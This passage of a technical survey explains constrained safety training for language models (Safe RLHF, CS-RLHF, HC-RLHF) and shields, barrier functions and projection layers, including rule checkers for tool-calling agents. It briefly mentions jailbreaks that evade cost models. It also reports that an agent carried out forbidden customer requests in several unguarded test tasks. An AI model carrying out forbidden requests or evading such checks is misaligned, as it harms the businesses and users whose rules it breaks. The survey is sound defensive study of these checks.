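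Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y. Since reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to ensure that, they replace it with a limit on the average:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b

In CMDP terms, a prompt is a starting state, and the cost is assigned once, after the last token. Training applies the usual primal-dual loop to R − λC and estimates expected cost with a moving average of the cost scores. Each update scales the multiplier λ by a positive factor above or below 1, so λ can become small but never zero.

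Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses. The budget b was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers flagged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. The final model's helpfulness rating in human comparisons also rose by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89 percent of comparisons, so it did not become less harmful by refusing everything.

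They also trained with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### What the constraint bounds

The constraint limits the average score that a learned cost model gives to responses to the training prompts. It does not guarantee that the language model will never produce harmful text, because individual responses can score above the limit, the cost model can give harmful text a low score, and the constraint does not cover other prompts.

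As with the pump, a limit on the average does not bound individual outputs. If no response scores below −6, an average of −3 still allows nearly half of them to score above zero. The measured 2.45 percent is far below what the limit allows, and the evidence for it is the crowdworkers' labels rather than the constraint.

A response with a low cost score can also still be harmful. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds classified between 84.54 and 95.62 percent of responses correctly, and the crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.53 percent of the time. Training makes this worse because it searches for low-scoring responses and will find some whose harm the cost model underestimates. Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model on new responses in every round, which corrects such errors only after they have appeared. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and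 colleagues, 2026) proposes training against the worst objective in a set around the estimated one. This would help if the set included the true measure of harm, but to choose such a set, a developer would have to know roughly how wrong the cost model can be.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts, just as the pump's expected hours above 12 depend on the mix of patients. An unchanged model can exceed the limit if jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) become more common. Safe RLHF trained only on single-turn exchanges, so its average includes no long conversations.

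### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to both the cost model and the multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces both.

They object that rankings force the cost model to give two safe responses different scores, and that k responses yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. They calculate that five responses are enough for the comparisons to push a safe response's score above zero. But the calculation fixes the safest response's score at −0.9. A cost model that can also lower that score can satisfy the comparisons and keep both safe responses' scores below zero.

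The tests by Pandit and colleagues are more convincing. Safe RLHF's cost model scored a response as unsafe when it told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the text mentioned lock picking. CS-RLHF's cost model is instead a classifier, fine-tuned on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. In a test with 1,000 prompts, it passed 786 of Safe RLHF's responses, and human experts confirmed 714 of those as safe. Safe RLHF's own cost model passed only 94, of which the experts judged 86 safe, so it rejected at least 628 safe responses. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured, and different prompts may explain only part of the discrepancy.

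The new objective is E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − b), with λ fixed. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, it does not reward reducing the expected cost below the budget b. In the pump example, an ordinary penalty of 8 points per hour makes the cautious regimen best for everybody. A rectified penalty of 8 makes the correct mix best, with one patient in five on the aggressive regimen. Up to that share, moving patients to the aggressive regimen adds reward without any penalty, and beyond it the added penalty outweighs the added reward. Any λ above 7.8 gives the same result, so the designer does not need to find an exact value. With λ = 7, however, every patient gets the aggressive regimen.

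Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the budget by at most R_max/λ, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. The proof assumes that the constrained optimum has a nonnegative reward; otherwise the bound doubles. Their classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a policy can exceed a budget of 0.5 by at most 0.5. With λ = 30, the highest value they describe, the bound is therefore informative only if R_max is below 15. They did not use R_max in training and chose λ by experiment, so the theorem guarantees little about the models they trained.

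They criticize Lagrangian training because it meets its constraint only on average, while jailbreaks make guarantees for each instance essential. Yet they acknowledge that their own objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", because a constraint on the worst response would make optimization brittle. The rectified penalty removes the average over training rounds that many Lagrangian guarantees rely on, but the average over prompts and responses remains.

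### The case for keeping the multiplier

The averaging over rounds is less of a problem in RLHF than in CMDPs generally, because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the policy that is best at a given λ:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β)

For each λ there is exactly one such policy, and its expected cost never rises as λ increases. If the optimal λ is positive, the policy's expected cost equals the budget, so no mixture of policies is needed.

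Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a harmful answer, with reward 2 and cost 1, or a refusal, with reward 1 and cost −1. Let β be 1 and the budget 0. With λ = 0, the best policy gives the harmful answer 73 percent of the time. The multiplier settles at λ = 0.5, where the policy gives each response half of the time and the average cost is exactly 0. The policy then meets the constraint even though half of its responses are harmful. A trained network only approximates this policy, so the formula does not prove that any particular model meets the constraint.

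The multiplier also has a practical advantage, because a budget keeps its meaning when a new round brings new prompts, whereas a fixed weight may have to be tuned again. In experiments by Pandit and colleagues, λ = 30 kept every response on the safe side of the threshold but made the model markedly less helpful. An adaptive weight between 3 and 10 left many jailbreak responses unsafe, which counts against that particular scheme.

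In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness 677 times and lost 455 times. On helpfulness, it won 602 times and lost 503 times. On 120 unseen jailbreaks, 106 of CS-RLHF's responses were scored as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the scores came from the same cost model that CS-RLHF had trained against. The human comparisons are better evidence, but even they do not show that a fixed penalty beats a multiplier, because CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

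Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, keep the multiplier and drop the separate reward and cost models. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons. Write ℓ(y) for the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The formula for the best policy then gives the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt:

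C(y₁) − C(y₂) = [R(y₁) − R(y₂) − β(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂))] / λ

Du and colleagues train one language model on the helpfulness comparisons and use it to calculate the difference in reward. They then train a second model so that the right-hand side predicts the harmlessness comparisons. This method requires two trained models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs.

Du and colleagues' bounds on lost reward and excess cost concern the cost function that they assume lies behind the annotators' choices, so in theory the bounds account for errors in the learned score. The bounds assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also require comparisons that cover the relevant responses well, unless the developer can collect more during training. The limit again applies to expected cost. On the PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA datasets, Du and colleagues report better results than SACPO, an earlier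 DPO-based method, and results comparable to its variant P-SACPO.

### Confidence levels and tails

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples and offers no assurance that the true average meets the budget. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It trains the model with a Lagrange multiplier under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their mean. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost from the m prompts set aside:

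sample mean + t · (sample standard deviation) / √m

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and the chosen error probability δ. If the bound exceeds the budget, the procedure returns no model.

With 4,000 held-out prompts, a standard deviation of 3, δ = 0.1 and a budget of 0, a model passes the test if its sample mean is −0.1 and fails if it is −0.05. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 49 percent of the passing model's responses still exceed the budget. The test makes the claim about the average more reliable, but it does not limit the score of any single response.

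Under the theorem, the procedure returns a model over budget with probability at most δ. This assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. The budget is also a less visible problem because they train the cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so a score of zero does not necessarily mark the border between safe and harmful text.

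In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B at δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. Every candidate passed the test, so these trials show that the pessimistic training worked but not how well the test catches models that exceed the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama3.2-3B once at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 percent of the time and more harmful 29 percent of the time.

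Another approach constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that requires first-order stochastic dominance over a reference policy, meaning that for every cost level, the new policy must be no more likely than the reference to exceed it. Suppose every response from the reference has a cost of 1. A policy with a cost of 0 on 99 percent of responses and 50 on the rest has an average cost of only 0.5, but it fails the condition because it sometimes exceeds 1 and the reference never does. Weighted versions of the condition control spectral risk measures, averages that can put more weight on the worst outcomes.

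Dominance prevents a policy from offsetting a few very harmful responses with many small improvements, which a limit on the average permits. But the standard is relative to the reference policy, so if half of the reference's responses score above zero, half of the new policy's may too. RAD also relies on a cost model to measure harm.

### Setting the price at generation time

A developer can apply a multiplier without retraining the language model. Chittepu and colleagues do this at inference time with a method called LARA. It samples responses from the frozen model to a small set of calibration prompts, then uses binary search to find the λ at which the estimated expected cost meets the budget. A decoder then uses R − λC as its score. In Best-of-N sampling, for instance, the model writes N complete responses and the decoder returns the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N gave the best results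 among the decoders they tried, approaching those of fine-tuned models.

Chittepu and colleagues connect λ to the expected-cost limit for methods that choose between complete responses, and call it a heuristic for methods that steer each token. The connection is loose even for Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring response instead of sampling with the formula's probabilities. In the example with the harmful answer and the refusal, estimating λ slightly too low, at 0.4, would raise the formula's expected cost from 0 to 0.1. With the same estimate, Best-of-10 would return the harmful answer almost every time, at an expected cost near 1. Real models have many more possible responses, which should make the jump less abrupt. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that calibration prompts may differ from those in use.

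Best-of-N can support a limit on individual responses if the decoder applies the rectified penalty to each candidate. Pandit and colleagues show that if at least one candidate meets the cost threshold, a large enough λ ensures that the chosen response exceeds the threshold by at most a small margin. With ten candidates, they report that more than 90 percent of responses were safe, compared with 60 percent for Safe RLHF. However, the limit applies only to the learned score, and the decoder still returns a response when every candidate is over the threshold.

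## Shielding: checking every action against a model of the environment

A shield uses a model of the environment to identify unsafe actions, and blocks or replaces them before they take effect. A Lagrange multiplier adds a penalty for violations but doesn't prevent them.

### From a rule to a table of safe actions

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank to explain how to build a shield. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. A controller learns when to open and close the valve to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear.

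The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. G(level > 0) requires that the tank never run dry. G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. The method works for safety properties, which are rules that can only be broken at a definite moment, after which nothing can undo the violation. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property, but "the tank is eventually full" is not, because a tank that isn't full yet can still fill up later. An algorithm converts the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them. The states record whatever the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve moved.

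The designer also supplies an abstraction, a second automaton that describes what the environment may do. It needs no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, such as the tank's energy use. But it must allow every sequence of events that the real environment can produce.

The two automata define a safety game between the controller and the environment. In each turn, the environment picks an observation, the controller picks an action, and both automata move to their next states. The controller loses if the play ever breaks the rule. The algorithm for solving the game starts with all the states in which the rule is intact. It deletes every state in which, for some observation, no action leads to a remaining state. Other states may then meet the same condition, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region, from which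 the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. In each of these states, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the play in the region.

Because of the deletions, the shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation later. A tank with 94 litres and a closed valve breaks no rule, but opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second, possibly with no outflow, so the tank could reach 100. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres. Similarly, once the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so an open valve has to stay open until the tank holds at least 4.

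For the drug pump, the rule is G(level ≤ 12), and the model gives the next level as x/2 + u. Every level from 0 to 12 has a feasible dose, so none is deleted and the winning region is the whole range. The shield allows exactly the feasible doses, up to 12 − x/2.

Looking one step ahead is enough here, but it would not be if the drug acted with a delay. Suppose each dose reaches the blood one step late, so the next level is x/2 + p, where p is the previous dose. A patient at a level of 10 with 8 units on the way is within the limit now but will reach 13 whatever the pump does, so the deletions remove that state. In the states that remain, the highest safe dose is 12 minus half the next level, or 12 − (x/2 + p)/2. At a level of 10 with 7 units on the way, the next level is 12 and the highest safe dose is 6. The simple rule would still allow 7 units, and the patient would be at 13 two steps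 later.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the policy a mask of safe actions before it chooses one. At a level of 10, the pump's policy could choose only doses from 0 to 7. A post-posed shield acts after the policy has chosen, passing on safe actions and replacing unsafe ones, so a dose of 9 might become 7. Preemptive shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts masks, while post-posed shielding also works with a finished policy trained without a shield.

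The safety guarantee does not depend on which safe action serves as the replacement, so Alshiekh and colleagues let their shield use an arbitrary fixed one. The choice may still matter a great deal to the user, since doses of 7 and 0 are both safe at a level of 10 but treat the patient very differently. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves the choice to the user and suggests a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest estimated long-run reward. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

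When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the learner can either receive a punishment for proposing that action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested both types. In their driving simulation, a deep Q-network without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while shielded versions never crashed and learned faster. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only a learner that submitted ranked lists of three actions and received no punishments found the best path. On the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. In the experiments where they report a time, building a shield took at most about two seconds. It can be this fast because the size of the game depends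 on the rule and the abstraction, not on the size of the network. The Seaquest network played from screen images, but the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The shield read these values from the simulator's internal state, but a real submarine would have to measure them.

### Safety and minimal interference

The theorem behind shielding has two parts. The safety part states that every run the environment, shield and learner can produce together obeys the rule, and that the shield always allows at least one action. This holds because the run starts in the winning region, and for each state in the region and every possible observation, at least one action leads back into the region. The shield allows only such actions, so the run never leaves. The proof does not depend on the policy, so it covers the first random actions of training as well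 as a finished network.

The second part is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only when it must. For every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the learner does next. Alshiekh and colleagues construct such an environment by giving equal probability to every move that the abstraction allows.

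Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction, and the shield may block actions that are safe in the real environment. Suppose the pump's abstraction rounds levels up to whole units. A patient at 9.2 then counts as a patient at 10 and can get at most 7 units, although 7.4 would be safe. A finer abstraction would allow more of the safe doses but have more states.

The theorem assumes that a Markov decision process describes the environment, that the abstraction covers everything this process can do, and that the run starts in the winning region. If the environment makes a move that the abstraction excludes, as a patient with weak kidneys could in the pump example, the game counts this as a win for the controller and the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues also show that learning algorithms proven to converge still converge under a shield, because the environment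 and the shield together form another Markov decision process. This result requires that the learner receive the shield's state as an input and that the shield choose replacement actions with fixed probabilities.

Pranger and Könighofer write that building the abstraction can take considerable effort and requires modelling languages that few reinforcement learning researchers know. Their library, TEMPESTPY, computes shields from a model and connects them to standard training software. Users have to supply the model and a function that translates each observation into one of its states, except in a set of grid worlds for which the software generates the models. An error in the translation function would make the shield look up the wrong state, which would undermine the guarantee just as an error in the model would.

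### Control barrier functions

Control engineers filter unsafe commands in a similar way, but usually for systems with continuous states, such as cars and drones, where nobody can list the states. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state that is nonnegative exactly in a chosen safe region. In discrete time, the filter allows only actions for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

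where η is between 0 and 1. If h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, so the system never leaves the region. In continuous time, the corresponding condition limits how fast h may fall and becomes stricter as h approaches zero. For many machines this condition is linear in the action, so a computer can find the closest permitted action many times a second.

For the pump, h(x) = 12 − x works, and the condition becomes u ≤ 12η + (1/2 − η)x. With η = 1, this is the familiar 12 − x/2. With η = 1/2, it allows at most 6 units at every level, so a patient with little drug in the blood approaches the limit gradually. Finding h is the hard part, because every state where h is nonnegative must have at least one available action that meets the condition. If doses act with a delay, 12 − x no longer works, since no dose given now can affect the next level. The region where h is nonnegative serves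 the same purpose as the winning region, but an engineer has to find it by analysis instead of by deleting states from a list.

### When a small risk is acceptable

A classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a violation. If a patient's response to the drug is partly random, this may rule out every useful dose. A designer might instead accept a small risk, such as a probability of at most 0.2 that the level exceeds 12 at some point in the treatment.

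TEMPESTPY handles such limits by computing each action's risk, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the policy takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualify. A delta-shield instead compares each action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state. With a delta of 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one.

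Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that limits of this kind do not guarantee overall safety. Applied to a course of treatment, their example has three steps. The last step carries an unavoidable 10 percent chance of harm. At each of the two earlier steps, the policy can take a cautious action with no immediate risk or a bold action with a 10 percent chance of harm. The risk of a bold action at either step is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a threshold of 0.2 allows it, as does a delta of 0.5. But a policy that is bold at both steps causes harm with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

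The discrepancy grows with the length of the treatment. If a bold action were available at twenty steps, each one would still have a risk of 0.19, but a policy that took them all would cause harm with probability 0.89. Each risk is calculated as if the policy will be cautious afterwards, but nothing requires it to be.

A shield with a memory could do better by allowing the bold action at the second step only if the policy was cautious at the first. Heck and colleagues therefore define a shield as a function of the history so far and the policy's current choice, which may be a random mix of actions.

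### Why no shield is both safe and maximally permissive

With a limit of zero, a classical shield keeps every policy within the limit and never alters a policy that already respects it. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

A small example with a limit of 0.5 is enough for the proof. A fair coin sends the system into a left or a right branch. In each branch, the policy can take a harmless action or a harmful one that certainly leads to the bad state. A policy that takes the harmful action in both branches always reaches the bad state, so a safe shield must intervene in at least one of them. Suppose it intervenes on the left. A second policy that takes the harmful action only on the left reaches the bad state half the time, which the limit allows. But in the left branch, both policies have the same history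 and propose the same action. The shield must treat them alike, so it alters the second policy even though that policy was within the limit. If the shield intervenes on the right instead, the same argument applies to a policy that takes the harmful action only on the right.

The limit applies to both branches combined, but a shield observes only the branch that occurs. With a limit of zero this doesn't matter, because the harmful action on the left is unacceptable whatever the policy would have done on the right. The proof would not apply to a component that could also query the policy for its action in the other branch. In a realistic problem, though, that component would have to run the network on every history that might have occurred, which amounts to verifying the policy in advance.

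### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues also describe two shields that each lack one of the guarantees. The shields differ in their assumptions about the branches that did not occur.

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible there. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q(s, d) the lowest it can achieve after making choice d. The shield accepts a choice as long as

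Σₖ Pr(hₖ) [Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)] ≤ ν − V(s₀)

where ν is the limit and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the history up to step k. Each term is the extra risk of one choice. In the three-step treatment with a limit of 0.2, the right side is 0.1. A bold first action uses up 0.09. A bold second action would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield replaces it, and the overall risk stays at 0.19.

The same shield fails on the two branches. The right side there is 0.5, and the harmful action uses up exactly 0.5 in whichever branch occurs, so the shield does not alter a policy that chooses harm in both. The optimistic shield never alters a policy that is within the limit, but it only guarantees that the actions taken so far could have come from such a policy. In their conclusion, Heck and colleagues list it among the shields that guarantee safety, but they treat it as unsafe in their theorem and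 experiments.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy will take the riskiest actions in the other branches. It starts from the highest risk that any policy could cause and allows only the safest actions until the policy's choices have brought this risk down to the limit. In the three-step treatment, the highest risk is 0.271, so the policy must first remove 0.071. The shield would replace a bold first action with a cautious one, which removes 0.081, and then allow a bold second action. In the two branches, it allows only the harmless actions. The shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but it alters many policies that would have met the limit anyway.

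A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the two-branch example, a saturated shield could allow the harmful action on the left and block it on the right, or the reverse. It could also allow the action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, which gives an overall risk of at most 0.5. Permissiveness alone is not enough to choose between these shields, so someone has to decide how to divide the risk between the branches.

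Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm that computes one directly, so they work towards one by extending the classical shield step by step. They go through recorded histories and choices, tentatively allow each choice, and compute the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would leave unaltered. If this risk exceeds the limit, they withdraw the permission. The order matters because allowing a useless choice early can leave too little of the risk limit to allow a more useful one later.

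The shield can also grow to permit more actions while the agent operates, but only between episodes. If it grew during an episode of the two-branch example, it would permit the harmful action in whichever branch the run took. Each enlarged shield would be safe on its own, but a policy that chose the harmful action in both branches would always be allowed to take it.

### How much the new shields allow

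Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone delivery models, and a power manager that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. In all four, some policy can avoid harm completely. The table gives the probability of harm with each shield and, after the semicolon, the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The constructed shield is the one built from recorded histories, and the drone results are for the smaller delivery model.

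| Environment and agent | Limit | Risk without shield | Classical shield | Additive delta-shield | Constructed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.2% |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0.125; 73.5% | 0.125; 96.8% |
| Power manager, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79.2% |
| Drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 65.6% |
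| Drone, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 0; 55.4% | 0.014; 100% | 0.011; 85.5% |

The greedy agent in the corridor already met the limit of 0.2 without a shield, yet the classical shield blocked 98 percent of its actions. The additive delta-shield, which allows a fixed amount of extra risk per action, often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield. On the power manager it allowed a risk almost fifty times the limit. The ordinary delta-shield did no better than the classical one, because the minimum risk was zero and any multiple of zero is zero. The pessimistic shield was also far too cautious.

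The constructed shield stayed within every limit, but it still blocked about 15 percent of the timid drone's actions, although that drone was already far below the limit. For a drone that chose its actions at random, it was no more permissive than the classical shield. A variant that ignores the history did better with the random drone, presumably because a random agent rarely repeats a history, so permissions for single histories are of little use.

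Most constructed shields nearly reached their final permissiveness within 40,000 construction steps. The version that grows during operation handled 700 to 1,800 queries per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. But the largest model had only about 87,000 states, and the method needs the exact probability of every transition.

### Shields for agents that call tools

A language model agent acts on the world through tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. There is no simple model of what a piece of text will cause, but a program can check a tool call's name and arguments. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a system that checks each call against rules about the order of calls and their arguments.

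One rule for a shop's customer service agent lets it retrieve an order only after it has successfully looked up the user, and only if the order belongs to that user. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the current contents of the shop's database. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of calls so far, translates the record and the rules into a logical formula, and passes this to a solver, which checks whether any continuation of the record obeys every rule. If none does, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can back up to a chosen point in the call, but with models available only through a commercial API it has to prompt again. After too many failures, it issues a harmless error call.

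Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the record compliant, and that every run that ends normally obeys all the rules. But their solver looks for only one good continuation, while solving a safety game means finding a strategy that succeeds however the environment responds. Suppose an agent that charges a card must later send a receipt, and sending a receipt requires a successful address lookup. Agent-C would allow the charge first, because the lookup might succeed. If the lookup then fails permanently, the run has to end in an error state, which the theorem does not cover. A shield based on a game would block the charge until the lookup had succeeded.

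The guarantee also depends on what the record contains. For rules that require a customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the customer's approval. Agent-C can check that the agent called this tool, but not that the customer said yes.

The evaluation of Agent-C used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations. Agents with Agent-C followed the rules in 100 percent of runs, as expected from the theorem. Utility, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, is more informative. On the retail tasks, it rose from 25.52 to 53.31 percent for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and from 76.52 to 80.46 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model at the time. This measure favours enforcement because it gives no credit for tasks completed by breaking a rule. On the airline tasks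 with Qwen3-32B, a simpler rule checker called AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C (38.67 against 35.83 percent), although it followed the rules only 79.33 percent of the time.

In 17 retail tasks where the simulated customer tried to get something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five (29.41 percent) without a guard and in none with Agent-C. But Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B by 44 percent, from 333 to 480 seconds. Prompting again instead of backing up also lowered the utility of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 42.11 to 36.52 percent on the retail tasks.

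Blocking alone cannot enforce a duty, such as completing a requested booking, because no single call breaks it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also points the agent towards calls that make progress. A group of language models translates a written manual into temporal logic and constraints on the calls' arguments. An algorithm then turns the temporal logic into a game between the agent and its environment, and marks which calls in each state are unsafe and which advance an open duty. If a travel manual requires a distance check before any booking, an agent that tries to book a train straight away gets a refusal that quotes the rule and suggests the check. The agent can declare itself finished only once it has met its duties or reached a preset number of calls.

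MENTOR can also change token probabilities while the model writes a call, making unsafe calls impossible and useful ones more likely. It still checks the finished call, because two individually acceptable arguments can form a forbidden combination.

Anand and colleagues report how often an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. MENTOR raised this rate by 14 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and by 3 to 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on four sets of tasks from MANTRA, their own benchmark. On banking tasks from AgentOrca, another group's benchmark, it raised the rate from 0 to 76 percent for the small model Llama 3.1 and from 82 to 90 percent for the stronger Qwen3.6. These figures are not comparable with Agent-C's 100 percent, which measures obedience to the rules whether or not the agent finished the task.

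Anand and colleagues describe the delay from shielding as negligible and report that the most expensive model for interpreting text costs 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per MANTRA task. But the shield depends on this model to convert the user's request and free-text tool results into the categories that the rules use. If the model records a distance of 400 kilometres as more than 500, the wrong rule will be applied even though the shield itself is working correctly. The translation of the manual is not guaranteed to be correct either, and weaker models translated it noticeably worse.

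*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) checks an agent's actions without using a language model. Its rules use only tests that a program can evaluate exactly, such as whether an argument matches a pattern or how many times the agent has called a tool. The verdicts are reproducible, but a rule about an "urgent reason" for flying business class has to be rewritten as a test of this kind before the system can enforce it.

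## Output projection layers: moving each output into the feasible set

A projection layer replaces forbidden outputs using a calculation that is differentiable almost everywhere, so engineers can make it the last layer of the network and train the two together. A shield also replaces forbidden outputs, but it does so from outside the network, and Min and Azizan point out that gradients usually cannot pass through it.

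### The nearest permitted output

Let z be the network's raw output for an input x, and C(x) the feasible set. The projection of z is the permitted point closest to it:

P(z) = the y in C(x) that minimizes ‖y − z‖²

The projection leaves a raw output unchanged if it is already in the feasible set C(x). Every raw output has exactly one nearest point in C(x) if the set is non-empty, includes its boundary, and is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

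For the drug pump, C(x) is the interval from 0 to 12 − x/2, so the projection just clips the dose. At a level of 4, the highest permitted dose is 10, and raw doses of 11 and 400 both become 10. The next level is 4/2 + 10 = 12 in both cases, so the limit holds however large the network's error is. But a raw dose of 11 suggests that the network has learned the limit slightly wrong, while 400 suggests a more serious problem, such as a broken sensor, a mix-up of units or a patient unlike any in the training data. The final dose is the same in all these cases, so the pump should also record the raw output.

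With several outputs, the nearest point takes a little more work. Suppose the pump gives two drugs in doses y₁ and y₂, and the second counts double towards a combined limit, y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 10. This has the form a·y ≤ b, with a = (1, 2) and b = 10. If z exceeds the limit by e = a·z − b, then every permitted y satisfies a·(z − y) ≥ e. The left side is at most ‖a‖ times the distance from z to y, so that distance is at least e/‖a‖. Moving from z directly against a reaches the limit after exactly this distance, which gives the formula

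P(z) = z − a · max(0, a·z − b) / ‖a‖²

For raw doses of (6, 7), the combined dose is 20 and the excess is 10. Since ‖a‖² = 5, the layer subtracts (10/5)a = (2, 4) and returns (4, 3), whose combined dose is 10.

When there are several inequalities, correcting a violation of one can violate another. Doses cannot be negative, but for raw doses of (0, 10) the formula gives (−2, 6). Raising the −2 to 0 gives (0, 6), which is over the combined limit again. The nearest permitted point is (0, 5), which neither correction produces. With more than one linear inequality there is generally no closed-form solution, so the layer has to run an iterative solver for every input.

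Min and Azizan's HardNet-Aff layer needs no solver, but it handles only lower and upper limits on weighted sums of the outputs. There can be no more sums than outputs, and no sum can be a combination of the others. The layer can then correct each sum without changing the rest. Its result is always permitted but is not always the nearest permitted point. If the only conditions are the combined limit and y₁ ≥ 0, the layer leaves the first dose unchanged and turns (6, 7) into (6, 2), which is farther from (6, 7) than (4, 3) is. If y₂ ≥ 0 is added, the layer no longer applies, because there are three sums and only two outputs.

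### Training through the layer

During training, the network computes z, the layer computes y = P(z), and the loss is evaluated at y. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the product of three derivatives: the loss with respect to y, y with respect to z, and z with respect to the weights. The second is the layer's Jacobian. When one linear inequality with normal vector a is active, the Jacobian is I − aaᵀ/‖a‖², which removes the gradient's component along a and leaves the rest unchanged.

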